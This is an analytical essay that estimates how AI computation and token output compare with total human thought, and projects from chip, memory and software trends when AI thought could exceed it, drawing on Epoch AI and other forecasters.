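Counting tokens gets closer to actual use, because a model produces them only when somebody runs it. If AI systems process T tokens a day, the ratio is

T / (H × s × m)

where s is the speed of human thought in tokens per minute and m is the number of minutes a person thinks each day.

Epoch AI sets human thinking speed at about 380 words a minute. It decided against counting the words people speak or write because that would probably miss most of their thinking. At three quarters of a word per token, 380 words is about 507 tokens, so an eight-hour workday comes to roughly 240,000 tokens. At the same rate, 8.2 billion people produce about 4,000 trillion tokens over 16 waking hours.

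Aschenbrenner puts human thought at 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of Epoch's figure. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks 10 words a second, or 800 tokens a minute. Switching from Aschenbrenner's speed to Dean's makes the estimate of humanity's total thought eight times larger.

Epoch estimated that in 2025 OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day and Google's processed about 35 trillion. Together, these give a ratio of AI to human thought of about 1 to 70. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is for tokens its models wrote, while Google's probably also includes text its models read.

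Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) gives more recent totals. It reports that Google was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, or just over 100 trillion a day. It also cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 5 billion a second, or 440 trillion a day, which makes the ratio of AI to human thought 1 to 9.

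Most of those tokens are text that models read. If a model reads eight tokens for every one it writes, as Epoch assumes for ordinary use, the world's AI was writing about 50 trillion tokens a day, and the ratio is 1 to 80. If it reads 25 for every one it writes, which is closer to how agents work, the ratio is about 1 to 240. AI could also have been writing more than 50 trillion tokens a day, since Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone was writing 19 trillion a day some months earlier.

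Tokens written are a better measure of AI thinking than total tokens, because agents read the same text over and over. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, over 85% of the tokens agents used came from cached prompts, which are text the model had already processed and saved. In one consultancy's logs, 96% of an agent's input was old conversation. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token conversation before each of ten steps uses a million tokens, almost all of them repeats. It still seems reasonable to give AI some credit for reading, because people also think while they read, and Epoch means its 380 words to cover reading as well.

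By that measure, AI may already be doing more thinking than people inside some companies. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If AI read 25 tokens for each one it wrote, it wrote about a million tokens a day per employee, roughly four times what an employee would think in a working day. If prompts were much longer, with 128 tokens read for each one written, the figure drops to about 180,000, which is less than an employee would think. In either case Meta still had 85,000 employees, so AI can exceed human thought in tokens long before it can replace the people.

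Capacity is much further along than use. Epoch worked out how many tokens the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips, the GB200 and GB300, could write at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. A chip reads a whole prompt at once, so its reading speed depends mostly on how fast it does arithmetic. It writes one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model and the saved conversation from memory again. Serving many users together saves time because one fetch of the model serves them all, but the chip still has to fetch each user's conversation separately.

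With prompts of 8,000 tokens, a rack of 72 GB200 chips can write about 400,000 tokens a second. There were 27,000 such racks, which together could write about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to 20 billion. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the total falls to 500 million. Human thought, averaged over a day, amounts to about 46 billion tokens a second for all people combined. So chips with about 40% of the world's AI computing power could already have produced tokens at almost half the rate of human thought on short prompts, and at about 1% of that rate on long ones.

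A token count gives every token the same weight, whether it comes from the best available model or from a small one summarising search results. A person's 380 words a minute is no better defined, because much of what people do with their minds, such as recognising a face or catching a ball, doesn't happen in words and is hard to convert into tokens.

### Completed tasks

Counting finished work avoids the need to compare one token with another. The unit is the digital worker, the amount of AI activity that gets as much done as one human employee, on tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI estimated how many of these OpenAI could run in 2025:

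1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 480,000 of them to run models. That is enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day.
2. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion parameters (its internal numbers) for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. A token therefore costs 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and OpenAI could generate somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. As a check, ChatGPT probably sent 4 billion messages a day, averaging perhaps 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for developers who use the model through their own programs gives 20 trillion. Combining both approaches, Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.
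4. At 240,000 tokens per human workday, 19 trillion tokens would be the output of 80 million workers.
5. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so there would be only 2.4 to 24 million workers.
6. Epoch combined the last two results into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

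The interval is so wide partly because the number of tokens an AI needs to match a given amount of human work depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a page in far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would amount to, but it uses far more than a person would to debug a program.

The same method gives a rough figure for the whole world. If AI was writing 50 trillion tokens a day in early 2026, and a day's work took 800,000 to 8 million tokens, there were 6 to 60 million digital workers, compared with about 3.6 billion employed people. This assumes that all those tokens were as useful as GPT-5's, which is generous because many came from small, cheap models.

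01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on a personal website, used three methods to estimate that global compute could support 6.8 million AI employees in early 2026. One method divides AI providers' combined revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of an AI employee. Running one on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model at the time, would cost about $691 a month, so the revenue would pay for 10.9 million. The method is quite different from Epoch's, but the result is within the same range.

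Epoch also divided OpenAI's computing power by the brain's. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so 10^25 FLOP would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. Part of the gap comes from comparing a brain that runs for 24 hours with an employee who works for eight. Counting only eight hours of brain time gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch's estimate.

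Most of the remaining gap comes from assuming that an AI needs as much arithmetic as a brain. To write at the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, GPT-5 would use between 1 and 5 trillion FLOP/s, which is hundreds of times less than Carlsmith's central figure and below the bottom of his range. GPT-5 can't do everything a brain does, but for the tasks it can do, counting workers in brain-equivalents makes the AI total look much too small.

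Completed tasks are the best unit for predicting AI's effect on an economy. They are less suitable for the 2035 forecast, because they cover only paid work of the kinds AI can already do. A person who spends the evening worrying about her children is thinking, but her thinking would not count toward the human total.

### How many agents the next chips could run

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a much larger estimate, based on hardware that mostly hasn't been built yet. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start with projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and the scarcest part of their supply. They calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make with that memory, then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run at once. The result is 33 to 171 million agents using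 today's leading models.

An agent in this count is one continuously running session. It runs all 168 hours of the week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so one agent works the hours of about 4.2 employees. Together, the agents would work the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. They would work the hours of 8 billion employees, or nearly one employee for every person alive.

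These figures are upper limits on use because they assume every chip runs agents all the time. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing power would serve paying customers. Those customers would then be using 7 to 34 million leading-model agents, not so far from the estimates for early 2026. The count also doesn't measure how much an agent gets done in an hour. An agent may write several times faster than a person thinks but spend half the hour on a mistake.

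The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. Dean describes a future chip designed for inference and supposes that a company has 1,000 of them. If the company fitted as many copies as possible into memory, it could run 440,000 at 45 tokens a second each. If it instead spread the model over groups of ten chips, it could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by over 90%, from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. It might still be better for a problem that a single copy has to work through in order.

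In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers, because experiments and training need the rest. According to Dean's summary, the company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, matching the thinking of 50 million people. His table for that quarter lists only 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, equivalent to 19 million people at the same human speed. Both are a tiny fraction of humanity. Dean's figures cover only one company's research staff, so the world total would be much larger. Even so, superintelligence can arrive in this very fast scenario long before AI does most of the world's thinking.

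The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects far fewer copies at first. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* he points out that models such as OpenAI's o3 can give better answers if they spend more computing power on each question. The first AI to match top experts might therefore be extremely expensive to run. He supposes that it costs ten times as much as a human expert on $300 an hour, and that a leading company has $15 million worth of computing power an hour to spend:

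($15,000,000 / $300) / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

The factor of 4 accounts for the AI working around the clock. He got $15 million by starting from OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour, and tripling it each year for three years. Spending has kept up with his assumption so far. Two years of tripling would give $45 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The tenfold cost is a guess, and if the AI instead cost the same as a human expert, the result would be 200,000.

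Even 20,000 such AIs could fulfil the 2028 forecast, but they would add almost nothing to the total amount of AI thought, which the 2035 forecast depends on. The shortage would probably be brief. Greenblatt estimated that their number could grow more than 20-fold a year as models became cheaper to run, and he told a reader that a shortage of three months or less seemed plausible.

### Whether quantity can stand in for quality

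All these totals can grow without AI getting any better. At 01.me's prices, the revenue that pays for 10.9 million AI workers on Gemini 3.1 Pro would pay for about 310 million on DeepSeek V3.2, a cheaper open model. 01.me marks the DeepSeek workers as not capable enough for the work, but a count of copies alone would rank them almost 30 times higher.

Extra copies do help when success is partly luck and a machine can recognise the right answer. If each copy has a chance p of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies solves it is

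1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each copy has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred copies and 99% with five hundred. OpenAI's proof about fluids, which took about 10,000 agents, suggests that a company can sometimes pay for enough copies to get a result that a single copy would be very unlikely to reach.

If p is zero, however, the formula gives zero for any number of copies. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which gives some idea of how common that might be. It had mixed results on another third. With a perfect checker, running many copies would turn those into successes, but it might not help with the tasks GPT-5 always failed. METR gave it only a limited number of attempts, so it might still have managed some of those tasks on a thousandth try. Epoch AI itself acknowledges that people can do many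 tasks that current AI can't, however much computing power it uses.

The best models of late 2026 still have this problem with ordinary office work. In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A second copy of the same model would probably fall short on much the same tasks.

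People have to spend time finding errors in AI work. Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies have about 10,000 employees in total. If 7 million digital workers did AI research and those employees did nothing but check the results, each employee would have 700 workers to check and about 40 seconds for each one's daily output. Automatic tests can do some of this checking, as they do in programming and formal mathematics. In other fields, most of the digital workers would be waiting for a human or working unchecked.

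Duplicated work is a weaker objection to the 2035 forecast than it first appears, because people duplicate each other's thinking too. Copies of one model often produce the same idea, and the token total includes every repetition. But millions of schoolchildren solve the same equations on any given day, and Epoch's figure for human thought includes them all. A forecaster who removes repeated thoughts from the AI total should also remove them from the human one. Duplication matters far more for research, where only the first discovery counts.

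Quality also matters more when copies compete for something scarce. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* considers a company whose best human researchers already have more good ideas than it has the computing power to test. An AI researcher whose ideas are no better than theirs would add nothing, and running it would take chips away from experiments, so the company should run no copies. This overlooks other ways copies could help, such as finding bugs before an experiment runs, but the argument about ideas seems right. In that situation, a slightly better researcher is worth more than any number of equally good ones.

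The best reply to these objections is that copies can share what they learn. Epoch AI argues that millions of digital workers could learn from their work in parallel, pool the knowledge and quickly pick up skills they lack. If 10,000 copies each spent one day in a different office and a company trained the next version on the results, that version would start with about 40 years of work experience, at 250 working days a year. No human employee can pass on experience so completely. Running more copies could therefore make later versions better, because each would start with more experience.

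No one yet knows how well this would work. Without continual learning, the copies can share experience only when the company retrains its models, and the company needs a way to tell good experience from bad, or every copy will inherit the same mistakes. If all the copies fail at a task, they also have little to share about it beyond the fact that they failed.

A reader of Greenblatt's post raised a more general problem with counting AIs in human equivalents. An AI can be very good at one part of a job and very bad at another, so no number of people is equivalent to it. Greenblatt replied that the count still makes sense for AI that is at least as good as top experts at everything, because each copy could then take any person's place. The count would be a lower bound, since the same AI might be ten times better than people at some of the work. By this reasoning, a count of AI workers now mainly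 measures how much AI is running, but it will mean much more if the 2028 forecast comes true.

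## When AI thought would exceed human thought

Each of these ratios turns into a date once a forecaster adds a growth rate. If human thought stays about the same and AI thought grows by a constant factor every year, then

years to crossover = ln(human total / AI total) / ln(yearly growth factor).

If people do 100 times as much thinking as AI, and AI thought triples every year, AI thought will match human thought in ln 100 / ln 3, or 4.2, years. If people do 1,000 times as much, it will take 6.3 years. If the ratio of 100 is right but AI thought only doubles every year, it will take 6.6 years. So a tenfold error in the present ratio shifts the crossover date by about as much as mistaking a doubling for a tripling.

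Human thought grows with the world's population, by about 1% a year, but this would delay a crossover in 2033 by less than a month.

AI thought can grow because companies install more and faster chips, better software lets the same chips do more, or a larger share of the chips runs models. Which of these count depends on the unit used to measure thought. Brain-equivalents measure arithmetic, so better software adds nothing to the AI total. If the unit is completed tasks, better software adds a great deal, and the forecast dates for AI thought exceeding human thought are years earlier.

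Raising the share of computing power used to run models gives only a one-time gain. OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power this way in 2025, so using all of it would little more than double the output, and the company would have to stop training new models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites Erdil's estimate that the best split between training and inference is roughly even. The share could rise further in the world as a whole, because many AI chips do other work. But even a fivefold rise in the share doing useful inference would add less than two years of growth at recent rates.

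### How fast the stock of chips is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it estimated in a *Data Insights* entry that quarterly additions to capacity had grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Epoch AI got both figures by fitting a trend to quarterly sales, though the first sounds like a measurement of all the chips in the world and the second like a measurement of new ones. They differ mainly because they cover different years. Epoch explains that additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An average that starts in 2022 includes that surge, so 2.5 is probably the better guide to the next few years. Epoch also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically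 significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

For a while, the stock can grow faster than sales. If a company buys 1,000 chips in its first year and then buys 2.5 times as many each year as the year before, its stock grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth, gradually approaching 2.5-fold. Something like this seems to have happened in 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, new installations grew 2.7-fold and the stock tripled.

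Growth rates over longer periods are similar. In an older Epoch AI series, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had multiplied by about 2.3 each year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the largest systems multiplied by about 2.5 each year, because companies used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast.

### Crossover dates in arithmetic

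In mid-2026 the world's chips could do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, all human brains together do about 410 times as much. With growth of 2.5 times a year, the crossover is ln 410 / ln 2.5, or 6.6 years, away, which puts it around the end of 2032. Other growth rates and brain estimates give these dates:

| FLOP/s per brain | 1.5 times a year | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
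|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | late 2029 | mid-2028 | late 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 10^15 | early 2041 | early 2035 | end of 2032 | mid-2031 |
| 10^17 | mid-2052 | late 2041 | start of 2038 | early 2035 |

In the central row, AI thought exceeds human thought before 2035 if computing power grows by at least about 2.0 times a year. The forecast could therefore hold under a moderate slowdown, but not if growth fell to 1.5 times a year. Musk's July estimate of about five years matches the central date for growth of 3.3 times a year.

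Uncertainty about how much computation a brain does matters at least as much as the growth rate. If AI computation grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, every tenfold increase in the estimate for one brain delays the crossover by two and a half years. With the highest estimate, the crossover comes just after the deadline even if growth is 3.3 times a year. Counting 8-bit operations, which doubles the AI total, would make the dates in the 2.5 column nine months earlier.

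All these dates are for capacity, with every chip running at full speed. If only a fifth of the capacity does useful inference, the central date is ln 5 / ln 2.5, or 1.8 years, later, in the autumn of 2034, just before the deadline. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply that only about a tenth of the nominal capacity does useful inference. If the same held worldwide, the crossover would come in mid-2035, and meeting the deadline would take growth of about 2.6 times a year.

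If the forecast is about how much thinking is done rather than how much could be done, the central case is close to even. That case also assumes computing power keeps growing at its recent rate for another eight or nine years.

### Why one projection is so much lower

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, projects only 10^7 to 10^8 brain-equivalents by 2030, or about 1% of humanity at most. This single-author paper borrows its title from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they use. Sharma accordingly starts from electricity instead of chip sales. He calculates AI's computing power as

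(φ × P / PUE) × η

where P is the electrical power that all data centres use, φ is AI's share of their computing, PUE is the allowance for cooling and other overheads, and η is the number of operations a computer does per joule of energy.

For 2030 he takes P from a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which comes to about 110 gigawatts. With a φ of 0.30 (the top of his range for 2024), a PUE of 1.3 and an η of 10^12, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That equals 2.5 million brain-equivalents at his central value of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, or 25 million at 10^15, the lowest value he considers. He allows elsewhere that AI's share could reach 0.60 by 2030, but that would raise the higher figure only to about 50 million. His inputs therefore don't support the upper end of his projection.

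Sharma's 2030 total is also only slightly larger than the computing capacity the world's chips already had in mid-2026. If that capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s by mid-2030, about 33 times his figure.

Electricity accounts for a factor of nine, which is most of the gap. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the AI chips Epoch had counted needed over 10 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year. If the power needs of the whole stock of chips also double every year, they will reach about 225 gigawatts by mid-2030, whereas Sharma's inputs leave about 25 gigawatts for AI computing.

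Efficiency accounts for a further factor of nearly four. Sharma holds η at 10^12, but the chips in Epoch's count already deliver about 1.5 × 10^12 at full speed, and would reach about 3.7 × 10^12 by mid-2030 on these trends. Part of this difference arises because his value is for real workloads, which run well below full speed. His central brain estimate is also ten times higher than Carlsmith's, which makes the final gap in brain-equivalents more than 300-fold.

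Sharma seems too pessimistic in assuming that efficiency won't improve before 2030, but his electricity figure is harder to dismiss. In the central case, AI chips alone would need about twice as much power in mid-2030 as the IEA expects all data centres to use. A forecaster who extrapolates chip sales should be able to say where the power would come from.

For 2035 he does allow efficiency to improve. Running one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people, at 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, would then take about 50% of the world's present energy use if efficiency improved tenfold, 5% if it improved 100-fold and 0.5% if it improved 1,000-fold. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, each share would be ten times smaller, so a 100-fold improvement would bring it down to about 0.5%, roughly twice the 0.24% that data centres used in 2024.

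### Adding gains in software

Forecasters who count copies of an AI, rather than arithmetic operations, expect much faster growth because they include gains in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of copies at a fixed level of ability could grow about 25-fold each year. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power available for inference.

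The estimate of a tenfold gain is based mainly on prices. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025 a model that scored better on MMLU, a wide-ranging test of knowledge, cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate of the growth in computing power on Epoch's older Nvidia series. As a check, they multiply the growth of AI companies' revenue by the rate at which the cost of computation is falling, which gives a similar result.

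They also offer a theoretical argument for the tenfold gain. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, and they suppose that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. However, a footnote in their paper gives a less favourable relation for language models. Developers usually get the most from a training budget by increasing model size and training data together. A model half as large then needs only about a quarter as much training compute, so halving the cost of inference takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would make inference only 3.2 times cheaper, and the number of instances would grow about eightfold a year.

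Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three factors:

- Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year.
- Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year.

The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. The first factor agrees with a comparison by Epoch AI, which found that Nvidia's GB300 was about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, or growth of 1.5 times a year over nine years. But the first two factors together imply that computing power grows 3.75 times a year, well above Epoch's latest figure of 2.5. At Epoch's rate, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year, almost the same as the eightfold growth implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote. However, Genewein and colleagues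 regard tenfold as conservative and cite evidence that algorithms may be improving more than threefold a year.

If effective compute grew tenfold every year for a decade, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of an AI that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people.

Prices have fallen faster than these estimates of efficiency suggest. Emberson and Roodman (2026), cited by Genewein and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold a year on average. An earlier summary by Epoch AI gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score. Competition between companies can also lower prices. Prices already reflect cheaper hardware, so a forecaster who multiplies the price decline by growth in computing power counts some gains twice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the underlying computing cost falls at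 least fourfold a year.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate the gain. Companies often make a cheap model by training it to imitate a larger one, and Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle overall. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents, in which case the price of that work would fall more slowly.

The effect on the crossover date is large. Counting from mid-2026, the 6 to 60 million digital workers would catch up with the world's 3.6 billion employed people on these dates:

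| Growth per year | Basis | AI workers equal employed people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | More chips, no gain in efficiency | Late 2030 to mid-2033 |
| 7.5 times | Epoch's chip growth and threefold efficiency | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| 10 times | Genewein and colleagues | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| 25 times | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |

Even at the slowest growth rate, AI thought would exceed human thought before 2035. These AI workers would have only the abilities of 2026 models, though, and somebody would have to find enough suitable work for billions of them. The growth estimates are for how many copies companies could run, and companies may not want to run that many.

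MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a starting population of 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, and consider how soon its research effort would exceed that of all human researchers and then that of all living people. If the number of AIs grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after 1.4 years and all 8.2 billion people after 3.5 years. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs can no longer grow and the number of AI researchers rises only fivefold a year, so reaching the same points would take 2.9 and 7.0 years.

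Growth in the number of AI copies is one way to connect the two forecasts. If expert-level AI starts with 100,000 copies and the number grows fivefold a year, it must arrive by about the end of 2027 for the copies to outnumber humans by 2035. If the number grows 25-fold a year, it could arrive as late as mid-2031.

### Tokens and Altman's date

Altman gave the end of 2028 as his date without naming a unit, but his forecast can be tested using tokens. OpenAI's and Google's 2025 token totals put AI about 70-fold behind humanity. If those totals describe October 2025, AI would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year to catch up by the end of 2028.

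That is faster than the growth in chips but much slower than the recent growth in tokens. According to Epoch AI, Google's token traffic and the world total have both been growing about tenfold a year. By spring 2026, the world's AI was reading and writing about one token for every nine that people think. At tenfold annual growth, it would pass the human total in spring 2027. The tokens that AI writes would pass that total on their own a year later, in spring 2028.

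Tenfold growth can't last long unless models come to need less compute to run. Epoch estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold a year. At that rate AI would pass humanity in early 2028 if reading counts as thought, and around the end of 2029 if only writing does.

At the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 chips alone could have processed about 36 times as many tokens as the whole world used, if every request had been short and every chip had run Kimi K2.6. If use grew tenfold a year and capacity grew 3.4-fold, use would catch up in a little over three years. Larger models and the long prompts that agents need would use up the spare capacity sooner, and Epoch thinks a shortage may already have begun for such work.

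Altman spoke of capacity, so a fairer test is how many tokens the chips could generate. At the end of 2025, the same chips could have matched almost half of human thought on short prompts, about 13% on prompts of 25,000 tokens (Epoch's estimate was 6 billion tokens a second) and about 1% on very long prompts. If capacity grows 3.4-fold each year, it will pass human thought around September 2026 with short prompts, September 2027 with 25,000-token prompts and September 2029 with very long ones. The 25,000-token case is the most relevant to agents because their coding requests average about that length.

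Altman's date falls within this range. If capacity for long prompts grew 4.6 times a year, as Li's index of agent work did up to mid-2026, it would reach the human total by about the end of 2028, even for the longest prompts. But Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Altman was describing a world with early superintelligence, and a model that capable might need far more computing per token.

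### Larger models instead of more copies

All the earlier dates rest on the assumption that companies will use efficiency gains to run more copies of equally capable models. But companies can instead use them to run better models at the same cost, and evidence from prices suggests that they often do.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, studied the prices of hundreds of models. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship models showed no clear trend, mainly because models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much, on average, as those that don't. Prices in the cheapest tier therefore fell by a factor of 1.9 a year, far less than the factor of 13 that Emberson and Roodman found.

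Both results can be right because Emberson and Roodman tracked the price of a fixed level of performance, while Du tracked the prices of tiers in which better models keep replacing older ones. A customer who always buys the flagship model gets a more capable one each year for roughly the same money, but not many more copies.

Customers have good reasons to pay more for a better model. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per written token as Kimi K2.6 and led it by eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company might well pay that much more if the better model can finish a job that the cheaper one can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that making AIs smarter will often achieve far more than doubling their number. Their example is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with the help of four strong players.

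Genewein and colleagues add that competition could keep pushing buyers towards larger models. In computer security, for example, cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, so each side has a reason to spend more. Companies might also use much of their new computing power for research or for generating training data, leaving less to serve customers.

None of this changes the dates measured in arithmetic, because a large model's operations count as much as a small one's, but it can change the other dates a lot. If companies put all their efficiency gains into better models, the number of copies grows only as fast as computing power, and the digital workers in the table catch up between late 2030 and mid-2033 instead of in 2028 or 2029. If the arithmetic used per token also doubled every year, the number of tokens written would grow by a factor of only 1.25 a year. It wouldn't reach the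 human total until about 2046, though the thinking behind each token would presumably be much better by then.

That extreme case is unlikely, because plenty of work doesn't need the best model. Epoch expects that in a shortage, everyday users would switch to smaller, cheaper models and the largest models would go to the most valuable uses, such as coding. The cheaper models could then raise the token count above the human total while the best AI was still too expensive to run in large numbers.

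## What could slow the growth of AI thinking

The crossover dates depend on trends continuing for years. In the central case for arithmetic, the combined computing power of the world's AI chips must grow about 400-fold by the end of 2034, which means roughly doubling every year. The 2028 forecast needs far less, because a single company could fulfil it with enough chips to train a better model and run a few thousand copies. A chip shortage or a fall in investment would therefore mainly threaten the 2035 forecast, and a pause in training mainly the 2028 one.

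### Memory and packaging

An AI chip contains a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough for the data to move quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's HBM, over 90% of its CoWoS (the main kind of advanced packaging), and only about 12% of its most advanced logic. These companies could get much more logic by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but to get much more HBM or packaging, they need suppliers to build new capacity.

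According to the estimates Epoch AI uses, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages these chips, could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Its packaging capacity therefore grew about 2.2 times a year, and the chips on each wafer also became faster.

Memory is the harder problem, because HBM competes with ordinary computer memory (DRAM) for the same factories. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), a Samsung executive expects HBM to make up nearly 30% of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20% in 2026, and some in the industry expect almost 40% by 2029. Switching factories to HBM would then roughly double its share in three years, while yearly sales of AI computing power would grow about 16-fold if they kept multiplying by 2.5 each year. The remaining factor of eight would have to come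 from more DRAM in total, faster memory, and chips that do more with each gigabyte.

Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips, meaning how fast they can move data to and from memory, has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. But some of that growth came from switching production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can't continue indefinitely.

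SK Hynix, one of three companies that make about 90% of the world's DRAM, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). It has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026. Memory makers benefit when customers fear a shortage, so there is some reason to doubt their forecasts for 2030. Construction times are better evidence. A new plant takes three to five years to reach volume production, and SK Hynix's next large sites will reach it in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026).

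The shortage already affects customers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages. You writes that hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Memory will therefore limit how many copies of an AI can run in 2027. Li and Bye's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents already accounts for this, and the 2028 forecast requires only a tiny fraction of them. The effect on the 2035 forecast depends on how long the shortage lasts. If the shortage held growth in computing power to 1.7 times a year until mid-2030, growth would then have to rise to about 2.4 times a year for AI to pass humanity before 2035. This would be difficult, but new memory plants would be opening by then.

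### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The leading AI companies can grow for a while even if chip production slows. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and You thinks the total would probably still be under half if it included the laboratories inside Google and Meta. The other chips do work such as running open models or AI for biology and robotics, and a leading company can rent some of them instead of waiting for new ones.

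OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal gave Anthropic more computing power but added no chips to the world's total.

If a group of companies has a share s of the world's computing power, and its own computing power grows by a factor g each year while the world's grows by a factor G, the group reaches a share S after

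ln(S / s) / ln(g / G) years.

In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start in spring 2026 with a combined share of 20% and grow fourfold a year, while the world's total grows threefold. They reach 80% after 4.8 years, in early 2031. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI's more recent estimate of chip sales suggests, they reach that share in spring 2029.

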